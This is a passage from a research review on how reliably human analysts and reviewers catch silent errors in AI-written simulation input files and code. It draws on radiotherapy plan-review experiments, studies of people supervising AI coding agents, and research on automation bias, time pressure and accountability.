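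- 5 finished but failed the comparison;
- 4 finished but produced no comparison, usually because the model couldn't find the reference;
- 16 ended because the model ran out of room for text, typically after looking things up repeatedly;
- 4 ended with errors that the model couldn't fix.

Of the 29 failures, 20 never produced a finished simulation, so nobody would have mistaken them for a result. The five rejected simulations may have been nearly right. In the one Bamber and Wong show, the average energy deposited matched the reference and the spread differed by about 2%.

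These results are more reassuring than MooseBench's, but the task was simple, and the model could compare its result with the reference and try again if they didn't match. An analyst who already had the right answer would seldom need the simulation. Without the reference, the five rejected runs would have looked successful.

### Which errors a run exposes

Taken together, the studies give a fairly consistent division between errors that a run exposes and errors that it hides.

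| Type of error | Example | What usually happens in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | A # used to mark a comment in a part of a PHITS file that doesn't allow it | Stops with a message |
| Invented command | A LAMMPS velocity option that doesn't exist | Stops with a message |
| Commands in the wrong order | A LAMMPS setting placed before the simulation box it refers to | Stops with a message |
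| Impossible geometry | Regions that overlap or leave gaps | Particles get lost, if any reach the faulty place |
| Equations that can't be solved together | The graphene model requested in a single prompt | Fails to converge |
| Wrong value or unit | A projectile speed of 2000; an inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s | Finishes with a wrong result |
| Wrong or missing physics | The methane equation without the density; a wrong boundary condition | Finishes with a wrong result |
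| Missing entry with a default | A neutron source left at 14 MeV | Finishes with a wrong result |
| Error in something this case doesn't use | A relief valve that stays shut; a diffusivity that has no effect | Finishes with a correct result |

Entries in different sections of an input file can also each be valid but not fit together, and Sato and colleagues recommend that code developers warn AI assistants about such errors. Assistants for other codes make similar errors. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on materials simulations, three agents left out an entry that separates the two groups of chromium atoms in a magnetic crystal, so the model contained only one group.

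Many errors that don't stop the run still leave traces in the output, but somebody has to know what the output should look like. The oversized box of atoms would have shown up in a picture, and the ball of water is ten times too heavy. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls errors that stop the run "loud" and says that silent ones can be found only by inspecting the script. Only the last row of the table fully fits that description, because there the result is right even though the file is wrong.

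Automatic running and repair therefore deals well with the errors in the first five rows, and an analyst can spend little time on them. The other rows still need careful review. The better models also still produce wrong values, units and boundary conditions and leave out entries, so the analyst should spend most of the review checking for these errors.

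## How many errors do reviewers of machine-made work find?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the wrong values and boundary conditions in AI-written input files analysts find. The closest tested case is radiotherapy planning, where software now prepares some plans and a physicist checks the inputs and output of the dose simulation before treatment starts. In an experiment published in September 2026, five physicists found most of the wrong doses in automated plans, but two of them missed every wrong safety margin, and the other three between them also objected to most of the correct margins. In an experiment a month later, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent errors in an AI agent's code. Neither experiment included comparable work done by people, so neither can show that reviewers did badly because a machine had done the work.

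### Why radiotherapy is the closest case

To plan a treatment, hospital staff take a CT scan, outline the tumour and the organs they want to spare, and enter the prescribed dose. They also add a margin around the target, because patients move and nobody can position them perfectly. A planning program then works out the beams and simulates where the dose will go. Most of this has a counterpart in an input file. The outlines and margins correspond to the geometry, and the material data come from a table that converts CT image brightness into tissue density.

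Silent errors also occur in treatment planning. In *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning*, Lack, Liang and colleagues (2018) describe an error in which the program or the planner picks the wrong density table. The simulation still runs, and the dose coverage of the target is off by only 1–3%. Their checking software found 17 errors of this kind at one US health system in 2016.

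Before a patient's first radiotherapy treatment, a physicist independently reviews the plan, checking the technical details and whether the dose meets the clinical goals. The physicist has some advantages over someone reviewing a reactor model, such as regular practice on similar plans, a picture of the dose laid over the patient's anatomy, and often a written standard for the main numbers. Reviewers of input files may therefore find a smaller share of errors than radiotherapy physicists do, although an analyst can usually spend longer on each file.

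### What physicists find in ordinary plans

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts, choosing errors that scored highest for frequency and severity in two incident databases. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, with at least six reviewing each chart. They found the error in 67% of the cases where they could have (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). The earlier examples use this 67% figure.

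The average hides very large differences between kinds of error.

| Seeded error | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam centre in the reference X-ray image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong beam centre in the planning program | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

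A physicist can compare two numbers to find a dose that differs from the prescription. A wrong CT scan is probably harder to notice because the outlines and the dose are consistent with it. An input file that an assistant built from an outdated drawing could be just as consistent with that drawing.

In *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, Ford and colleagues (2012) reviewed incident reports from two clinics, including 292 incidents that could have been serious, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. The physicist's plan review could have caught 63%, and no other check could have caught half. Seven checks together could have caught 97%, and adding more did not help.

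These percentages are closer to an upper limit than to a detection rate, because they count every error that a check could reveal, even if the reviewer would miss it. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) reports how many errors physicists caught in practice at one institution. Over three years, 125 potentially severe or critical errors that a physicist's review could have caught went through that review, and the physicists caught 47 (38%).

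The 38% detection rate could be too low or too high. Staff may not report errors that they simply corrected, which would make the real rate higher. The database also omits errors that nobody found, which would make it lower. Physicists reviewing mock charts for a study may have been more careful than on a working day. The choice of baseline matters because a 38% detection rate leaves about six in ten errors in the file, about twice as many as a 67% rate.

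Later papers have sometimes overstated these results. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a paper on reviewing automated plans, reports 113 errors in the mock charts. The charts contained 17 errors, and 113 was the number of data points, each of which was one physicist's chance to find one error. The paper also presents the 63% and 97% as shares of errors that people actually detected.

### Automated plans with wrong entries

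*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicists review plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool designed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The user uploads a CT scan and enters the dose, targets and margins on a form, and the software draws the outlines and produces the plan. The version in the experiment was a prototype that clinics do not yet use.

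Court and colleagues had the tool make plans for 20 prostate patients, half of them deliberately difficult cases. The written standard was 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction, and a margin of 5 mm around any lymph nodes. Five plans departed from this standard. One had a dose of 66 Gy, three had a margin of 3 mm all round, and one had both errors.

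Five physicists with three months to ten years of experience reviewed all 20 plans. They had the written standard but not the form where the user had entered the numbers, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers in a real clinic might not look at it. Nobody told them to pay attention to margins.

A reviewer who checked only whether the dose covered the target on the screen would have missed the wrong margins, because every plan met its dose goals for the target volume it had been given. When measured against the correct volume, the dose that at least 98% of the prostate target received fell from a median of 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

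#### Wrong doses

According to Court and colleagues, the physicists identified 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never objected to a correct one, but the paper's counts don't quite support the 80%. Four of the five physicists found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found what was wrong in the second ten. The list of cases has one wrong prescription in each group, so they found seven out of ten, or 70%. If the second group had two, as reported in the results section, the figure would be 80% only if three physicists found both and the other two found one each. Both figures are similar to or higher than the 67% for ordinary plans, but they come from only a handful of observations.

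#### Wrong margins

The table gives the results for margins in the first review of the 20 plans. The numbers of false alarms are calculated from the specificity, the share of correct plans that a physicist left alone.

| Physicist | Wrong margins found (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 13% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| D and E | 0 each | 0 each | 100% |

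The five physicists' average detection rate was 60%, but no individual's rate was close to that. Physicists D and E did not comment on margins. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and a random choice of 18 would have a 63% chance of including all four wrong ones. For physicist C, who flagged ten, the chance would be only about 4%. C could therefore evidently tell wrong margins from right ones to some extent, though six of C's ten objections were mistaken.

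The false alarms came from how the physicists checked the margins. Two measured them by hand on the screen, which is difficult because a margin is a three-dimensional shell around an irregular and sometimes small shape. The third remade them in RayStation, the program in which the physicists were reviewing the plans, but the Radiation Planning Assistant had made them in Eclipse. The two programs process shapes differently, so adding 6 mm to the same outline gives slightly different results, and a physicist may mistake the gap between them for an error.

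Court and colleagues suggest, from a limited literature, that different programs should agree to within 1 mm. At the back of the prostate, the margin was 3 mm instead of 4 mm, so the error was only 1 mm, about as much as programs may differ anyway. In the other directions the error was 3 mm, and a reviewer who knew how much disagreement to expect might have been able to tell it from a difference between programs. An analyst who rebuilds part of a reactor model in a second code faces the same difficulty and needs to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

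Two attempts to help the physicists failed. In the second ten plans, the name of each target volume included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but this made no difference. Court and colleagues suspect that reviewers did not expect to find information in the names. The physicists then reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline, 5 mm outside the target on every side, for comparison. Their specificity did not improve. For the prostate, 5 mm was neither the correct margin nor the wrong one, so the physicists still had to judge small gaps by eye.

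#### What the physicists' results mean for AI-written files

In the experiment, two of five qualified reviewers missed every wrong margin, which is strong evidence that an ordinary review can miss a serious error in a machine-made plan. It is weaker evidence of how often reviewers miss such errors, because it included only four wrong margins and five reviewers from a single institution.

It also doesn't show that automation made the physicists careless. They raised many other concerns, including poor outlines, missed dose limits and an artificial hip that the plan had not allowed for. Three of the five checked margins, which Court and colleagues note is in line with an earlier survey of how physicists review plans. Physicists D and E may never check margins, whoever made the plan. That would support the view that the checking procedure matters more than the author.

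The seeded errors were wrong entries by a user, not mistakes by the software. The closest equivalent for input files is a wrong pressure in the prompt, which the second engineer has to notice without seeing the prompt.

Ziadeh and Knoche found less automation bias when experts did familiar tasks. Court's physicists were experts doing a familiar task, but this evidently did not guarantee that they looked at the right item. Their years of experience made no visible difference to whether they noticed that the margins were wrong.

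The team is now changing the form so that it shows a clinic's standard margin by default and warns users who change it. The team intends both changes to reduce the number of wrong entries, because Court and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on reviewers to find them.

### Earlier tests of the same tool

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested three human approval steps in the Radiation Planning Assistant. Participants thought they were evaluating how easy the tool was to use and did not know that the cases could contain errors.

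Four trainee radiation oncologists compared ten prescription forms with the patients' prescriptions. Two forms contained an error, and the trainees found 75% of the errors on average. Two of the four missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which appeared in a dense list. After the developers reorganised the form, five new trainees found every error. The groups were tiny, but the result is encouraging for AutoSAM's review file, where a person also compares extracted values with a source. The layout of those values could matter as much as the analyst's care.

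In a study by Nealon and colleagues, five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans with three errors among them. Four therapists found and rejected all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans, which shows that a reviewer can notice an error and still let it through. The paper gives the overall rate as 83% in its summary and 87% in its results, and the individual scores average to 87%.

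In the last and least successful test, Nealon and colleagues deleted ten slices from the outline of a target, leaving a visible gap, and asked physicists to approve the outlines. The first physicist found one of two errors before a software fault stopped the test. After the restart, none of the physicists found the missing slices. They said they were not used to being responsible for outlines, and they found the report they had to read overwhelmingly long. Nealon and colleagues decided to require a thorough review by a radiation oncologist instead of counting this step as a check on the outlines.

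The participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. The therapist who approved the faulty scans rated their confidence at five out of five, as did the first physicist and one of the trainees who had missed an error.

### Silent errors in an AI agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. This experiment comes closer to an analyst's work with an assistant because the machine wrote the text the participants had to check and, as far as they knew, made the errors in it. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, so they were less expert than the physicists.

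Each person completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them in the other two despite containing an error. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

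Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which Dissanayake and colleagues had a result. As with the radiotherapy charts, the rate depended heavily on the error. Participants fixed the refund error in 75% of attempts. They succeeded in 8% of attempts at the hardest task, where the program wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

#### Where the checking went wrong

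Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the participants got with each silent error.

| Stage reached | Number of tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these stages. They recognised 32 of 71 errors (45%), more than they fixed.

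Most of the failures happened because participants checked something irrelevant. They ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. An analyst would be making a similar mistake by using a steady-state run to look for the relief-valve error. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

This failure differs from the one in the early flight simulations, where participants stopped looking at the gauges. Most of the programmers did look at the assistant's work, but they needed to know which risks to check for, so a general instruction to check it would probably have achieved little.

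#### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the error in place. Their average confidence was almost the same when they fixed the error. After seeing their results on the first three tasks, they fixed more errors in the next three (51%, compared with 28%), but their confidence was no more accurate. An analyst's confidence in an AI-written file is therefore weak evidence of whether the file is right.

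Asking participants how thorough they had been was more useful. The sixteen who fixed one silent error but missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

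More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors: beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For simulation work, this suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the code and the physics rather than their familiarity with AI assistants.

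#### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. A similar pattern would follow from the attention account.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people contributed to the 9%, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks, although the difference in their results remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Overall, participants did no better on silent errors that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, engineers with a good assistant will almost always be working in the worse condition, because the assistant rarely fails and nearly every file they check follows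 a correct one.

### Does it matter who reviewers think wrote the work?

Several recent experiments showed programmers the same code and changed only the label saying who wrote it. Of these, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring error detection. Its 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed code change. Some changes were wrong, and the label attributed each change to either a person or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but reviewers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complicated.

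Two other experiments used code with seeded errors but did not report how many the reviewers found. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. A note that the code's author had used AI did not change the engineers' ratings or the number of comments, but giving the author a junior job title lowered the ratings. If the study had counted the comments that identified a seeded error, it would have been a much larger test of detection than any in radiotherapy.

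In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners. The practitioners looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, up to 60% longer for complex code, but did not scan it more thoroughly. The researchers did not assess whether participants found the faults, so the extra time could reflect better checking or only hesitation.

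An AI label sometimes makes people more suspicious. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two repairs to insecure code, then told them that a person had written one and AI the other. AI had in fact written both, but some participants switched to the repair they now thought a person had written. By contrast, Saarland University (2025) observed programmers at work and found that those paired with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions uncritically than those paired with each other.

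These results can be reconciled, because labelling work as AI-written doesn't give reviewers months of experience in which the assistant was nearly always right. According to the research on complacency, such experience reduces checking. Singh and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers have no general prejudice for or against AI-written work, but much weaker evidence about how carefully an analyst checks after seeing fifty correct input files.

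### The missing comparison

Finding out whether AI assistance lowers the detection rate would require the same reviewers to check hand-written and AI-written input files containing the same errors. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with nuclear, fluid-dynamics or structural analysts. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, also recommends controlled experiments that measure how many defects reviewers find.

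The closest data from finite element analysis come from *MarkovSim* (2026), which describes an AI system that builds engineering models and pauses for approval. In 18 runs, a "proxy engineer" reviewed the work at 134 points, approved it at 79.9% of them and made 27 corrections. All 27 concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. These figures don't measure how many errors were in the work that the reviewer approved.

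There is also very little evidence on how often experienced people make errors when setting up such simulations by hand. For *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a user with eight years' experience of PHREEQC, a code for the chemistry of water and minerals, worked through 75 problems in about four and a half hours. In 13 of them, the simulation gave a result that matched none of the answers offered, or the user found information missing. Of the other 62 answers, 60 were correct. One person working quickly isn't a benchmark for analysts in general, but the result is a reminder that hand-made simulations also go wrong, mostly during setup.

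The missing experiment might need only about twenty analysts. Suppose analysts find 67% of the errors in hand-written files and 50% of those in AI-written ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 130 data points for each kind of file, or somewhat more if analysts vary widely in skill. Gopan and colleagues obtained 113 from eight physicists, or about 14 each. The analysts should first use the assistant on real work for several weeks to get used to it, and the researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found.

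Putting the same errors in both kinds of file would isolate the reviewers' behaviour. It would not show which files end up safer, because an assistant makes a different number and mix of errors from an analyst. To find that out, the researchers would also have to give an assistant and an analyst the same source documents, have each produce a complete file, and count the errors left after review.

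## How time pressure and the effort of checking affect review

Programmers who fixed an AI agent's silent errors spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed them, although some of that time went into the repair. How long reviewers spend on an AI-written input file depends on what their company does with the hours the assistant saves and on whether they think each check is worth the effort.

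### Where the saved hours come from

The verification burden is the time and effort needed to establish that a machine's output is correct. Reviewers may spend much less time than that. The time an assistant saves is

$$\text{saving} = (\text{writing} + \text{checking by hand}) - (\text{prompting} + \text{checking with AI})$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst takes 80 hours to write a file and a colleague takes 20 hours to check it. If an assistant cuts the analyst's work to 10 hours of prompting, the total falls below the original 100 hours only if checking takes less than 90 hours.

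| Hours spent checking the AI-written file | Total hours | Saving | Detection rate | Errors left out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | None | 99% | 0.1 |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 70% | 67% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 85% | 24% | 7.6 |

The last two columns assume that the first 20 hours of checking finds 67% of the errors, and that every further 20 hours finds 67% of the remaining errors. Real checking is less regular. For example, a reviewer who has misunderstood MCNP's sign rule will miss the wrong density however long they look.

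Cutting the check from 20 hours to 5 raises the saving from 70% to 85%, but more than doubles the errors left in the file. For a five-hour check to leave only 3.3 errors, the assistant could introduce no more than about 4.4. The 50% saving that analysts expected from Microsoft's drafting tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hours of checking they assumed.

The time pressure is worse if the company uses the saved time to produce more files. In the 80 hours that one file used to take, the analyst can now prompt an AI to write eight. If the colleague still has only 20 hours for checking, each file gets two and a half hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what programmers have written about the subject, describes the same worry that even if teams spend more of their time reviewing, the extra code may use up that time too. Some programmers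 think that engineers already spend longer reviewing AI-written code than they would spend writing it, but these are opinions and are not based on timed work.

Checking an AI-written file can also take longer because the engineer who submits it knows less about it. A reviewer who finds an odd value in a file a colleague wrote can ask where it came from. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer complains that authors now answer such questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that". The reviewer then has to find the reason, which used to be the author's job.

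*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a company trial in late 2024 of an AI tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested repairs. When the tool showed reviewers these repairs, they spent 5.5% longer looking at the code. They felt responsible for checking the repairs as well. The increase disappeared when the developers hid the repairs unless reviewers chose to open them. The trial measured time, so it can't show whether reviewers caught any errors by looking longer.

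### When a check does not seem worth the effort

One explanation for skipped checks is that people weigh the effort against what they expect to gain. On this account, a reviewer makes a check when

$$\text{chance of finding an error} \times \text{hours saved by finding it} > \text{hours the check takes}$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one entry in a hundred is wrong, and that finding a wrong entry now would save 20 hours of rework later. By that estimate, checking an entry would save an average of 12 minutes of rework. The reviewer therefore looks up a density, which takes two minutes, but skips recalculating a flow resistance from the drawings, which takes three hours. After a run of good files, the reviewer may lower the estimate to one wrong entry in a thousand. The average saving is then 72 seconds, so the reviewer stops checking densities too.

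No reviewer works this out explicitly, but the account explains how careful people can skip checks. Their choices may still be bad for others. The reviewer in the example, for instance, considers only the rework. If a wrong flow resistance could contribute to an accident, three hours of checking might be well worth it.

If this account is right, people will rely on a machine more when its output is harder to verify, even if they have nothing else to do. Most human-factors research had linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically ones where verifying the machine's output was complex. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the same review for an estimate that faulty decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

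Experiments that varied effort directly had mixed results. In the annotation study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, annotators corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Lyell and colleagues found no effect of complexity in their prescribing experiment, though they suspected that their complex scenarios were too easy.

Reviewers also seem to move towards checks that take less effort when the code is written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 code reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took, with 1 taking the most. Running the code or trying it out had an average rank of 5.98 for changes written by people and 4.91 for changes written by AI. This shift may be sensible for code with good tests, but it is a poor one for input files, because simply running the file exposed only about 3% of the seeded physics errors in MOOSE.

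### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Under a deadline, time spent checking one entry leaves less time for the others. The clearest experiment on time pressure and AI advice comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Over half had more than 15 years' experience.

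Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had ten seconds per image, with a countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often far from correct on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often experts followed wrong AI advice by using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted every case in which an expert was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but moved to the wrong side when shown an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side.

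| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error over all images, working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error over all images, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| How far experts moved towards the AI's estimate (0 = not at all, 1 = completely) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

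Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions*, which reanalyzed the same data, found that the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that wrong advice did more damage under time pressure, because the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. This conclusion is less certain because each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases. The difference between the averages is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

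The 7% rate (19 in 280) understates the share of wrong advice that the experts followed, because the 280 includes all the images on which the AI was right. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without AI, and the study can't rule this out because nobody judged the images twice without it.

The experts were slightly more accurate on average with AI and only ten seconds than they had been alone with no time limit. A company under pressure might reasonably see that as a reason to use the AI, but an average error across many images is a poor guide to a safety calculation, where one wrong entry can make the result wrong.

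Experience was associated with a larger difference in reliance on the AI than the time limit was. In the later analysis, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience. An expert with over 15 years of experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than one with under five, three times the effect of the time limit. However, only two of the 28 participants had under five years, and experienced people may differ in other ways.

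A ten-second countdown is also very different from a safety analyst's deadline. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each one. An analyst has days and can decide which entries to trace, so the result is most relevant to quick judgements within a review, such as whether a pressure or a heat loss looks about right.

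According to Rosbach and colleagues, other experiments disagree about the direction of the effect, with one finding that people depended on automation more when time was short and another finding that they depended on it less. Both results could fit the explanation that people weigh the time and effort each step takes. People in a hurry will skip checking the machine's output if checking takes time, but they may not use the machine at all if consulting it takes time. An analyst with a finished AI-written file is in the first situation.

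### Hurried reviews of code

No experiment seems to have given programmers or simulation analysts different deadlines for reviewing AI-written work and counted the errors they found. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, assumes that large organisations were short of code reviewers even before AI agents began writing code.

Surveys at least suggest that the pressure exists. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, about four in ten developers felt more pressure to review quickly than before. One said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that managers planned around how fast AI could write code without accounting for review. Such planning leads to the situation in the last row of the table of hours, even if nobody decides to check less.

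*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which strict shipping deadlines led programmers to prioritise writing code over reviewing it. Under pressure, reviewers may inspect changes hastily, approve them with little comment or leave them unreviewed, and are then more likely to miss defects. This is also plausible for input files, but it doesn't show how many more errors engineers would miss under a given deadline.

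### Does accountability make people check?

If people skip checks that bring them too little benefit, making them answer for the result should make them check more. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. Participants imagined working in customer service or marketing and reviewed AI-written material that contained factual errors. The experimenters told some participants that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

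In one experiment, participants approved or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another wrongly offered free shipping on every order. Other experiments used a refund report that didn't mention a missing charger and a clinic schedule that had no room for a doctor's break. One recruited 160 retail workers so that the task would resemble their own jobs.

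In all six experiments, participants who felt less accountable described themselves as more complacent. More complacent participants were more likely to accept wrong material. With the social media posts, each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting one wrong post and 60% higher odds for the other, but there was no clear association with accepting the correct posts.

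The evidence is weaker than six consistent experiments might suggest. Le and Kunz randomly assigned participants to high or low accountability, but based the main analysis on how accountable participants said they felt. Any link between felt accountability and complacency may therefore arise because conscientious people report more of the first and less of the second. Where they measured acceptance of wrong material, they found no direct link with accountability, only an indirect one through self-rated complacency.

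The experiment closest to a busy analyst's situation varied workload. Some participants read that they had several other urgent tasks, and some had a long and detailed refund procedure to follow. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only among participants who had both. Accountability may therefore matter most for reviewers who have a complicated model to check and other deadlines to meet, although the participants only imagined their workload.

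In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts, using an AI dashboard. The dashboard had misjudged three applicants per post. Participants had up to ten minutes per post. One group received ordinary instructions. A second group also read that similar systems made errors, so they should check the assessments. A third group read that they were legally obliged to verify the assessments, were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it.

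The warning about errors led to some extra checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of applicant details, compared with 8.3 for the group given ordinary instructions. In the second task, the warned group's clearest increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, which could not reveal the dashboard's errors. Telling people they were responsible made no reliable difference to their checking.

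Neither message improved the choices. Each group picked an average of between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly than the group with ordinary instructions rated theirs.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that all participants in a laboratory study expect to be judged, which would hide the effect of telling them they will be. They also cite a flight-simulation study in which making people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. A sentence about responsibility in a company's instructions may do little, but their experiment doesn't rule out an effect from a manager regularly asking reviewers how they checked the relief valve.

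In the last experiment by Le and Kunz, complacent participants were more inclined to accept a wrong letter when they expected to be judged on following the procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on the result. Kupfer and colleagues cite contrary research in which accountability for the process improved decisions and accountability for the outcome did not. This conflict matters for quality assurance because a signed checking record mostly shows that somebody followed a procedure. It is unclear from this evidence whether engineers should be held accountable for following the checking procedure or for the result.

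### What scientists and developers report

Field surveys show what people do outside tasks designed by researchers. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program, mostly at US universities. Those who used AI tools rated how much the tools had helped their productivity.

The best single predictor of a high productivity rating was how many lines of AI-written code a scientist usually accepted at once (a correlation of 0.31). Scientists who made less use of testing, code review and similar practices also tended to feel more productive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. If so, they would be counting the hours saved on writing code but not the hours needed to check it.

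The survey can't show that these scientists accepted more errors. It didn't measure the code or the time spent, and someone who accepts 200 lines at once may rewrite half of them later. The number of lines accepted explained only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Still, the survey gives a reason to distrust estimates of time saved that come only from the tool's users.

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who program, including software developers, then watched another 14 build a small application with their own AI tools. Of those surveyed, 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

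All but one of the 116 respondents had at some time accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, since a single bug in a career would count. A more informative finding is that respondents who said they read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). However, both measures are self-reported, and careless readers may also fail to notice some of the bugs.

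About half of the people with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years.

The developers whom Latif and colleagues observed said that checking took up much of the time AI had saved, although the study did not time the checking. One developer kept code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the AI to generate it, and he planned to fix any bugs later. Asking for a new version would have cost more money, whereas keeping the doubtful one cost nothing until a bug appeared. The money he had already spent should not have affected that choice.

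### Where deadlines come from in safety analysis

In radiotherapy, the physicist has to finish the review before the patient's first treatment. In nuclear power, deadlines come from construction schedules, plant restarts and regulators' questions. The US government has also limited how long the regulator may take.

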